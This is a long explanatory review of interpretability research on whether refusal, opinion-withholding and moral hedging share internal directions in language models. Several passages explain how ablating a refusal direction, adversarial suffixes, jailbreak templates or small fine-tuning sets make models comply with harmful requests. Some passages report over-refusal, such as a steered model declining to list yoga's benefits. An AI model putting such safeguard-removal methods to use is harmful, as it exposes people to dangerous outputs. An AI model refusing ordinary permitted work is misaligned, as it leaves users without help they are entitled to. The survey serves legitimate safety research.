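# Do refusal, opinion-withholding and moral hedging share internal representations in language models?

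## What are refusal, opinion-withholding and moral hedging, and how does one look for them inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants first train them to predict text, then train them further to be helpful and to hold back in some cases. An assistant declines requests it treats as harmful, avoids giving its own political views, and often gives no verdict when someone asks whether an act is right or wrong. These habits look related from the outside, since in each case the user doesn't get what they asked for. Whether they are also related inside the network is a question for interpretability, the study of models' internal computations. The answer matters in practice because people already edit models' internals to remove refusals, and an edit aimed at one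 of these habits could weaken another.

Suppose someone asks how to read a neighbour's email without the password, and the model replies, "I can't help with getting into another person's account." That is refusal: an answer that declines to do what the user asked, and, unless qualified, declines because the request looks harmful. (Refusing a request that is in fact harmless is over-refusal.)

Opinion-withholding means declining to state one's own view on a contested, usually political, question. A model can do this by refusing outright or by setting out several sides. For example, if someone asks whether it thinks the voting age should drop to 16, it might reply, "Supporters point out that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax. Opponents doubt that most are ready. Much depends on how you weigh the two."

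Moral hedging is answering a moral question without committing to a verdict, by qualifying the answer or presenting opposing views. A model asked whether it is wrong to lie to a dying father about a family quarrel might say, "Many would call it a kindness, though others think honesty matters most at the end. It depends on what he would want." Moral hedging overlaps with opinion-withholding, and a noncommittal answer about abortion is an example of both. Abstention is the broadest of these terms and covers withholding an answer for any reason, including missing knowledge or an ambiguous question.

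The answers about the voting age and the dying father are fluent, on topic and polite, and a reader in a hurry would say that the model had answered. Most automatic judges would too, because the usual measurements of refusal sort answers only into "refused" and "complied". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This rule works tolerably for harmful requests, but its result for the voting-age answer is arbitrary. The same content counts as a refusal with "As an AI, I don't take sides" in front and as compliance without it.

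A trained classifier is less brittle, but it still sorts answers into the same two categories. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used one on models they had pushed towards refusing in eleven different ways. The refusal rates were nearly equal, but the answers were very different. Some stressed that the model is not human, some tersely expressed confusion, and some cited illegality or harm.

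*Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Yanni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing a purpose-built measure. Javed and colleagues put questions about human rights to seven models. They define hedging as mentioning an opposing perspective, rather than expressing uncertainty. Their instructions to the automatic rater distinguish eight cases, and three count as hedging. In these, the answer gives the opposing view equal weight, mentions it but plays it down, or only alludes to it. An answer that raises the opposing view in order to refute it does not count. In one of their examples, a model asked whether members of one group have a right to return to their country opens with "Yes". Asked the same about another group, it writes a long, well-organised answer with arguments for and against. A judge that sorted answers only into refusal and compliance would label both as compliance. The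 definition suits moral hedging and the balanced form of opinion-withholding, but Javed and colleagues chose questions on which they think a model ought to commit, and they accept that hedging is desirable where the matter is subjective.

### Directions in a model's activations

To look for any of this inside a model, one starts from its activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer for each token. The main one is the residual stream. Each token begins as a vector x with d entries. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

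x(next layer) = x + attention(x) + MLP(x)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. In the models examined in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), d is 3,584 or 4,096. The working assumption of most of this research is that a property such as "this request is harmful" corresponds to a direction, a vector of length 1 in this d-dimensional space, and that x extends further along that direction when the property is more strongly present.

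The simplest way to get a direction is the difference in means. Arditi and colleagues ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted:

r = mean(x on harmful) − mean(x on harmless)

They did this at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They kept the candidate that, on separate prompts, best switched refusal off and on while disturbing little else, and scaled it to length 1. Their claim that a single direction controls refusal is based on this direction. However, r represents whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, which may include topic, tone and length, so it is not guaranteed to represent refusal.

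A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. A linear probe computes w·x plus a constant and classifies the property as present when the result is above zero, so its weight vector w is also a direction, though not necessarily the same one as r. A probe can score well by memorising labels instead of detecting the property. Researchers check for this with control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they give words random labels, train the same kind of probe, and see whether it also does well.

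A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels. It is a second network that rewrites x as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, and x is approximately the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by that latent's value. To find the latents associated with refusal, Joad and colleagues computed how often each one was active on harmful prompts that the model refused, subtracted how often it was active on benign prompts that the model answered, and took the ten with the largest difference. The rebuilt x is imperfect, so this kind of analysis misses some of what the model computes. For the autoencoder used in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals.

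These methods only read. To find out whether a direction does anything, one has to write to it, and there are two standard ways, with r of unit length:

- Steering: x′ = x + αr
- Ablation: x′ = x − (x·r)r

For example, take x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). Ablation gives (0, 4), because it removes the whole component of x along r, which is x·r = 3. The experimenter chooses α when steering, but ablation always removes the full component. Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour needs the direction. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, a model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. When they ablated the direction at every layer, models complied with harmful requests that they had refused before.

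The size of α means little on its own, because activations are much larger in some models than in others. Joad and colleagues needed α = 100 in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama to get similar effects. Raj therefore sets the size of the push as a fraction of the typical length of x at that layer.

### Four senses of "sharing a mechanism"

Papers that report a link between two behaviours can mean quite different things by it. From weak to strong:

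1. *Alignment.* The directions for the two behaviours point a similar way.
2. *Probe transfer.* A probe trained on one behaviour also detects the other.
3. *Intervention transfer.* Steering or ablating the direction for one behaviour changes the other.
4. *Shared machinery.* The same features, or the same circuit (a subnetwork that implements a particular function), produce both.

Most people who ask whether refusal and moral hedging are "the same thing" in a model are asking whether the two share machinery. None of the other findings establishes that they do.

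Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. For a refusal direction r and a moral-hedging direction v, both unit vectors, it is c = r·v, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ablating r removes the part of v along r, cr, and leaves the perpendicular part, v − cr, which has length √(1 − c²).

When the cosine c between the two directions is 0.19, removing the shared component from the unit vector v leaves a length of 0.98. When c is 0.75, it leaves 0.66. The signal that survives along v is 1 − c², or 96% in the first case and 44% in the second. The directions share a component in both cases, but the overlap is small in the first and large in the second, so reporting a shared component without the cosine is not very informative.

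If r is fixed and v points in a uniformly random direction, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/d. For d = 4,096 that is 0.016. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this baseline and notes that a cosine beyond 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. A cosine of 0.19 is about twelve standard deviations from zero, but ablation at that cosine still leaves 98% of the vector's length.

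The 1/√d yardstick is also too lenient, because a few directions carry much of the variation in activations, and vectors built from activations tend to fall among them. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the effect at one layer of Qwen3-14B in *SteerCheck*. They compared random directions with a steering vector meant to make the model less sycophantic. When the directions were drawn evenly from the whole space, their cosines with the steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.014, as the formula predicts. When they were drawn from within the eight dimensions of greatest variation, the standard deviation was 0.338, roughly 1/√8, and one in twenty cosines exceeded 0.574.

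They then ran a test closer to how researchers build directions. They kept the same pairs of contrasting examples but randomly flipped which member of each pair counted as positive, which should scramble the concept while preserving everything else. A quarter of the resulting vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. The evidence comes from two related families of Qwen models and mostly from a single behaviour, so the exact figures will not carry over. Still, given these results, a cosine of 0.4 between refusal and hedging directions would be weak evidence that the two share a representation.

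Directions can also appear aligned merely because they share a baseline. Joad and colleagues found cosines of typically 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds of refusal, and they computed most of those directions by subtracting the average of one common pool of benign prompts. If the averages for harmful, unanswerable and benign prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign average to the other two would then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even if harmful and unanswerable prompts had nothing in common except not being benign. This does not show that the measured cosines arose that way, but it suggests that zero is the wrong null hypothesis for directions with a common baseline.

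Even when two directions are really aligned, their cosine similarity is a poor guide to how steering along one affects the other's behaviour. Raj built directions for seven behaviours, including refusal, in four models. Steering along each direction at seven depths and measuring the other six behaviours gave 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between the cosine and the change in the other behaviour was 0.29, or 0.04 when signs were ignored. Cosine therefore weakly predicted whether the other behaviour would increase or decrease, and barely predicted by how much. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the Qwen model's directions had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had no behavioural effect.

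Luo and colleagues found a tight relation among their scrambled vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But they were comparing variants of one direction by their effect on that direction's own behaviour, which is easier to predict than a refusal direction's effect on hedging. Raj's result is more relevant here, although the seven behaviours tested included neither opinion-withholding nor moral hedging. Raj also scored the model's choice between two fixed answers, which left no room for a balanced answer.

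**Probe transfer.** If a probe trained on refusals of harmful requests also fires on balanced answers about gun control, the two behaviours may share an internal representation, or the probe may have learned to detect talk of weapons. A probe uses any regularity that helps it classify, whether or not the model uses it to decide what to write.

Tiwari and colleagues measured that gap in Gemma-2-9B, on a task that instructed the model to give false answers about factual statements. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder once by how heavily a probe for truth weighted them, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 of each ranking had 12 in common. Ablating latents from both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones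 flipped 1%. Over five resamplings of the data, the contrast shrank to 10.5% against 5.9%. The latents the probe weighted most heavily therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are a poor guide to which latents drive it.

Other work also finds a mismatch between probing and steering. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions that strongly influence later computation lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with the restricted probes improved by a median of 118% in Gemma and 17% in Llama. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best steered it, although the gap was less clear for "unknown", the concept behind abstention, than for truthfulness or sentiment. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*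 (2026) also cites a case in which steering worked although a probe could not detect the property. So a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate either.

**Intervention transfer.** This is much better evidence, because it concerns what the model does. It still falls short of shared machinery, for several reasons.

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its behaviour somewhat. Luo and colleagues compared a steering vector with random vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount, and the random vectors produced on average 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. If steering along a refusal direction makes a model hedge more, the first thing to rule out is that any equally disruptive vector would have done the same.

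Ablating one direction can also change another in later layers, even when the two are perpendicular. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) constructed a second refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means one. As the formula above predicts, ablating either direction left the activations' component along the other unchanged at the point of the edit. In later layers that component shrank, because the layers in between are not linear. They propose a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the model's expression of the other unchanged at every layer.

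Steering and ablation can also give different results for the same pair of directions. In Luo and colleagues' data, steering with vectors that had a cosine near 0.30 to the real one still produced 73% of its effect. Ablating one of two vectors at that cosine leaves 95% of the other's length. Joad and colleagues saw a similar split in behaviour. Steering along any of their eleven directions increased refusal in much the same way, which looks like one mechanism. But ablating the safety direction removed refusals of harmful requests while leaving a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, which looks like more than one mechanism.

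In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used directions extracted from text alone to steer image generation in models that produce both text and images. In one model, these directions had 84% of the effect of directions extracted from images. The paper also cites earlier findings that multimodal models often use disjoint circuits for the same task in text and images. As far as the paper reports, nobody has shown both results in the same model for the same concept, but both could hold, and the same direction would then control behavior produced by separate circuits.

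**Shared machinery.** Showing that behaviours share machinery requires identifying the components they share. For refusal, Joad and colleagues come closest. They found a small core of latents active across all their refusal categories, and a larger set specific to particular styles or domains. This evidence about features has two gaps. First, they read the latents only at the token just before the answer begins. Separate computations, one recognising harm and one recognising a missing detail, could both activate the same "decline" latents there, and they leave earlier positions to future work. Second, several of the shared latents received different descriptions on different datasets, harm-related on one and capability-related on another, so it is unclear whether each represents a single concept.

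Closing those gaps requires intervening on the named parts themselves. Removing them would have to weaken both behaviours more than removing equally disruptive random parts does, while leaving ordinary answers intact. The last condition is needed because all of a model's answers use some of the same parts, if only for grammar.

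## Is refusing harmful requests controlled by a single direction?

Arditi and colleagues claim that a single direction controls refusal of harmful requests. They tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they ablated the refusal direction while the model answered 100 harmful instructions, and added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones. Without these interventions, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones. Ablation sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and addition made the models refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, ablation cut the share of answers containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier rated safe from 97% to 15%.

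They called the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". "Necessary" refers to the ablation result, and "sufficient" to the result of adding the direction. Neither word implies that the direction is the only one, since ablating it could stop refusal even if refusal also depended on other directions.

The direction isn't always necessary for refusal, at least in Llama 2. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 70B with the direction removed complied with 62.9% when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), but only 4.4% with its default one. Qwen 7B, also with the direction removed, complied with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with one. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules, but the same text had little effect on the Qwen models, so the wording alone doesn't explain the gap.

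Arditi and colleagues used the name "refusal direction" only to describe the direction's function, and wrote that it might instead represent harm or danger, or resist any simple interpretation. When they added the direction, Gemma 7B declined to list verbs in the present continuous because this would be "illegal and unethical". It also declined to write a persuasive essay for lowering the voting age, calling the request "unethical and potentially harmful". The model may have treated these requests as dangerous, or the direction may only have pushed it into declining, and it then gave the reason that most often follows "I am unable to".

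### Many directions, perhaps one route

Subtracting one average from another gives a single vector, so it can't show whether other vectors would have worked as well. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other vectors using gradient descent. They adjusted a vector so that the model would refuse harmless requests when the vector was added, comply with harmful ones when it was ablated, and still answer harmless requests as before under ablation. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating this vector worked about as well as ablating the difference in means, with fewer side effects.

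They extended the search from single vectors to whole regions, which they call concept cones. A cone of N dimensions contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors. For N = 2 this is a quarter of a plane: b₁, b₂ and everything between them. If refusal had exactly one direction, no cone with N above 1 would work. To test each cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as N grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

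The directions in a cone could still all control the same mechanism, so Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for refusal directions that met their stricter test of representational independence. They found several, each generally weaker than the last but all clearly more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. They also checked whether the model uses one of these directions or whether it was only an artefact of the search. Adding text to a harmful prompt could lower the model's expression of the direction, and that text got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

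From this they concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This conclusion calls for caution, as they partly acknowledge, because they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers. They had produced those answers by steering and ablating the original difference-in-means direction, so the search rewarded any vector that reproduced one way of refusing and one way of complying. It could find many ways to produce that behaviour, but it was poorly suited to finding different kinds of refusal.

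In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) study what happens after a steering vector enters the model, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For each response, they compared the steered and unsteered activations and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the next word. They then kept only the most important connections, held everything else at its unsteered value, and measured how much of the steering effect remained. About a tenth of the connections (900 out of 8,790 in Gemma, for example) recovered 85% of the effect. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing by themselves.

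In Gemma and Llama they repeated this with three refusal vectors. One was the difference in means, and they trained the other two on example answers by different methods. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the vectors acted through largely the same circuits, which overlapped by about 90% or more. This measure can overstate the overlap because it counts a small circuit wholly inside a larger one as complete overlap. But the circuit found for one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while a random circuit twice the size recovered less than 10%. The vectors' most important entries also overlapped more than chance would predict.

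Cheng and colleagues did not test Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Different vectors may act through the same circuit in some cases and not in others. Cheng and colleagues also added all three of their vectors at the same layer, and they traced the circuit that carries the effect of an added vector. When a model refuses without an added vector, it may also use other parts, particularly earlier ones that detect what the request is about.

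Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, offer a possible explanation for why such different pushes have the same result. They found that a model's later layers pull nearby activations together, so that activations tend to settle in separate regions, or basins. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusals and another for compliant answers. Moving an activation into the refusal basin at a single point in the text was enough to make the model refuse a benign request. If this explanation is right, any vector that carries an activation over the boundary would lead to a refusal, whatever its exact angle. The refusal result is a case study of one model, and they did not test the explanation on the cones.

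### Is the request harmful, and should the model decline?

A model could represent a request's harmfulness and its own decision to refuse together or separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two in the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. Because harmfulness and refusal usually occur together, they studied harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused.

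Zhao and colleagues found that the exceptions, meaning harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused, grouped differently at two stages of processing. When the model had just read the request, they lay closer to other requests that were equally harmful or harmless. Just before the answer, they lay closer to other requests that the model was about to treat the same way. Zhao and colleagues took a difference in means at each stage and called the results the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, so ablating one would leave 99% of the other's squared length. This low cosine is weaker evidence than usual for two separate concepts, because a model might encode a single concept differently at two stages.

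Steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering it along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A model that represents a request as harmful should then answer "Certainly", even though the word sounds like agreement. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction flipped answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

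The result with the harmfulness direction is strong because the model's answers moved against its usual tendency to refuse. The result with the refusal direction is harder to interpret. If that direction simply makes words like "No" more likely, the model might represent the request as more harmful and still answer "No", which would hide the change in its judgement. Zhao and colleagues report similar results with other wordings and models, but a cleaner test would offer two answers unrelated to agreeing or declining.

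They also turned the harmfulness representation into a classifier, which labels a request harmful if its activations lie closer to the harmful group. This shows how often a model's wrong behaviour goes together with a right internal label:

| Model | Harmless requests it refused, labelled harmless | Harmful requests it accepted, labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
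| Qwen 2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The over-refusal figures are good evidence that these models represent harm and refusal separately. When the models refused harmless requests, they usually still represented those requests as harmless. The figures for accepted harmful requests are much weaker evidence outside Llama 2. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2, more than 40% of the accepted harmful requests were represented as harmless, so in many of those cases the models seem to have failed to recognise the harm.

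If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, two earlier findings that seem to conflict can both be right. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix (a string of text optimised to get past refusal) reduced activation along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to the level seen with harmless requests. They noted that this contrasted with an earlier finding that such suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that suffixes and jailbreak templates generally weakened the refusal signal and in some cases left the harmfulness signal high, whereas persuasive rewording sometimes made the model represent the request as harmless.

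One of their results suggests that two stages are not enough to explain refusal. They fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, and the models began to comply with new harmful requests. The harmfulness representation hardly changed, and they report that the refusal representation hardly changed either. If that is right, whether a model refuses depends partly on something other than these two directions.

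Cheng and colleagues' results provide some evidence against Zhao and colleagues' account. They studied how refusal vectors act through individual attention heads, which select earlier tokens and copy information from them. When they translated the vectors' contributions through these heads into the vocabulary words they favour, the words concerned both refusal and harm, such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "malignant". They take this as support for the view that the two concepts are intertwined. That evidence is fairly weak, because refusals routinely mention harm and a vector that promotes refusal would favour such words anyway. Another of their measurements fits Zhao and colleagues' account better. Holding the selection of tokens at its unsteered values reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, while holding the copied content fixed reduced it by 64%. So the refusal vector mostly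 changes the content the model carries forward and does little to redirect its attention to different parts of the request.

### Refusal before chat training

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each chat model and measured how strongly it appeared in the corresponding base model. In all four base models for which they report results, the direction was strong on harmful instructions and weak on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. This is surprising if the direction represents declining, because base models have been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. Arditi and colleagues concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation. They also assumed that base models don't refuse, which would make it more natural to read the direction there as representing harm.

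*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) reported that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base models already had. A steering vector taken from the chat model could both induce and bypass refusal in the base model.

Base models may refuse because recent training data contain text written by ChatGPT and similar assistants, which the models could have learned to imitate. LLaMA 1 7B, trained on data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, was an exception to the pattern of chat training strengthening what was already present in the base model. In the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, the authors accepted as a limitation that the pre-training data of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 are less transparent. But contamination can't fully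 explain refusal in base models. One of the authors reported in the same discussion that Pythia 12B, whose training text also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when given a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, though the author called many of these refusals incompetent. Base models may therefore learn that assistants decline some requests even without assistant transcripts to copy, and the training text seems to affect how strongly they act on this.

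### Refusing because of an instruction

A model can also refuse harmless requests because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with refusals of harmful requests. In one example, Qwen 2.5 3B follows such an instruction and declines to analyse the differences between nuclear fission and fusion, in a refusal that reads much like one prompted by harm.

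They asked how many directions it takes to control each kind of refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions up to which control improves before levelling off. They used sets of one, two, three and five directions, built in three ways, in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. An intervention counted as successful only if it changed the behaviour as intended and the answer stayed coherent. They tested addition on 50 harmless requests, and ablation on 50 requests in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

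In Wang and colleagues' two models, Qwen and Llama, one direction controlled refusals of harmful requests nearly as well as several did, whether the directions were added or ablated. Three ways of constructing that direction worked about equally well in Qwen, and two of them worked in Llama. This fits Arditi and colleagues' result and much of Wollschläger and colleagues', because one direction can be enough even if many different directions would each work. The evidence is somewhat mixed on whether combining directions helps, since it did in Gemma 2 2B but made little difference in Qwen or Llama.

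Ablating even five directions didn't cleanly remove refusals that the models were instructed to give. It was ineffective in all four settings in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but badly damaged the coherence of the answers. Ablating the directions for harm-based refusal also did little to stop instructed refusals.

However, Wang and colleagues' comparison varied more than the reason for refusing. They found the harm-based directions by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, and the instruction-based ones by contrasting refusals with affirming answers to the same harmless request. This may explain some of the difference in dimensionality. Also, getting a model to answer when it has been told to refuse everything means getting it to disobey, so the instruction-based directions may have more to do with following instructions than with refusing. The finding that the harm-based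 directions hardly affect instructed refusals is firmer than the difference in dimensionality because it doesn't depend on how the instruction-based directions were found, though it rests on two models.

### What opinion-withholding could share

If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, opinion-withholding could share the refusal representation but not the harmfulness one. A question about the voting age isn't dangerous, so a model has no particular reason to represent it as harmful. Something else, such as a representation of the question as contested, could lead to the same decision to decline. The over-refusals reported by Zhao and colleagues show that a model can decline a request without representing it as harmful. If opinion-withholding works this way, a withheld opinion would come with a strong refusal signal and a weak harmfulness signal. Ablating the refusal direction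 would make the model state a view, and ablating the harmfulness direction would change little. None of these studies tested this hypothesis, because none measured whether a model gave its own view on a political or moral question.

Instructed refusals, like opinion-withholding, involve declining requests that aren't harmful, yet they didn't depend on the harm-based refusal directions. Joad and colleagues also point out that models refuse for different reasons and in different styles. So there may be no single "decline" step that all triggers share, and opinion-withholding could share representations with either the harm-based refusals or the instructed ones.

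Balanced answers are even further from what these studies measured. Arditi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues counted refusals mainly by looking for stock phrases, which can miss balanced answers. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction while a model processed a request for an essay about the voting age, it flatly refused on grounds of harm and did not survey both sides. This is one example from one model, and the request was not for the model's own opinion. Finlayson and colleagues found a refusal basin and a compliance basin in Llama 3 8B, and a balanced answer might lie in either or neither. If it lies in the compliance basin, ablating the refusal direction would not change it, and refusal could share a mechanism only with outright refusals to give an opinion.

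## Do refusals made for different reasons share one direction?

Three studies from 2026 compare refusals that the same models make for different reasons: the request is harmful, the model lacks the knowledge, the question is ambiguous, or the task is beyond the model's abilities. None covers opinions or moral verdicts, but they are relevant to both because opinion-withholding can share a general mechanism for declining only if models have one.

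Joad and colleagues cover the widest range, sorting prompts from four benchmarks into eleven kinds. Six kinds are requests that a model should decline on grounds of safety, content policy or professional limits, such as hate speech and unqualified legal advice. Four kinds come from CoCoNot, a benchmark that Brahman, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *The Art of Saying No* (2024). They are harmless requests that a model can't properly fulfil: incomplete requests, indeterminate ones, unsupported ones (such as transcribing a recording that a text-only model can't hear) and "humanizing" ones, which treat the model as a person. The last kind comes from XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. For each kind, Joad and colleagues took the difference in means between 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign ones.

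Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compare only refusals for missing knowledge and for harm, but they control the wording much more tightly. They built 213 sets of four questions, each set on one topic and in nearly the same words. In their example, the knowledge question asks for the phone number of an invented character in a novel, and the harm question asks for the number of a named person in the user's apartment building. Two control questions, which a model should answer, ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and of the building's management office. Subtracting the model's representation of each control question from that of its partner gives a knowledge direction and a harm direction. They did this in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, both as released and after further training on when to decline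 unanswerable and harmful questions.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) adds ambiguity as a third reason. Its experiments mainly use Qwen3 4B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, with 64 matched pairs of prompts for each reason. One ambiguous prompt asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and its match specifies the 2006 film. A question about who wrote an invented novel is paired with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock is paired with a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

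### How similar are the directions?

| Study | Models | Reasons compared | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Eleven kinds | −0.06 to 0.92, typically 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Son and colleagues | Eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters | Missing knowledge, harm | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Ambiguity, missing knowledge, harm | 0.09 to 0.19 |

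The last two rows both include refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for harm. The cosine between their directions is at least 0.70 in one row and 0.19 in the other, where the directions are nearly orthogonal.

Son and colleagues also report a figure that sounds stronger than their cosines. They took the bisector b of the two directions, the unit vector halfway between them, and found that each direction's projection onto b was 0.92 to 0.95. They concluded that the dominant part of each refusal direction is shared. But the projection follows from the cosine alone. For unit vectors k and s with cosine c,

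k·b = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

The projection adds no evidence because it follows from the cosine. A cosine of 0.70 gives a projection of 0.92, and 0.79 gives 0.95. Even two perpendicular directions would give 0.71, and Itai and colleagues' directions would give 0.74 to 0.77.

Differences in how the teams chose their contrasting prompts probably explain most of the spread in the cosines. In Son and colleagues' worked example, both controls replace a person with an institution, because the team told the model that wrote the controls to prefer public institutions and official contact points for both kinds. Subtracting the controls therefore leaves a "person rather than institution" component in both directions, whether or not it has anything to do with refusal. If that component made up half of each direction's squared length and the rest were unrelated, the cosine would be 0.5.

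Son and colleagues checked whether shared wording could explain their result. The activations for the two kinds of refusal were less alike than those for the two kinds of control at every layer of every model, and they took this to rule out shared wording. But the same pattern would be expected if the two controls resemble each other because both ask about institutions. A second collection of 125 matched sets of questions, based on XSTest, gave a cosine of 0.76 in Qwen 3.5 9B. This makes it less likely that the result was specific to the first set of questions, but it would not remove a confound that came from the method itself.

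The harm and knowledge questions also overlap in subject. Son and colleagues drew their topics from areas where harm refusals arise, including stalking, forged documents, account takeovers and weapons, and then changed the target to make the knowledge version. A model may decline to give an invented person's phone number both because the question is unanswerable and because it asks for private contact details. Son and colleagues then kept only the sets in which all six models refused both questions, which favours knowledge questions that provoke a plain refusal. Models often don't refuse when they simply lack the knowledge. On one set of open trivia questions, the released Llama 3 8B gave a wrong answer 42% of the time and refused 31% of the time.

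Joad and colleagues' cosines also show the influence of prompt sources. Their eleven directions fall into two groups, one with seven safety and policy directions and the other with the directions for the four harmless CoCoNot kinds. By their published values, the average cosine is 0.71 within the first group, 0.64 within the second and 0.42 between them. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, since directions from separate samples of the same kind have cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99.

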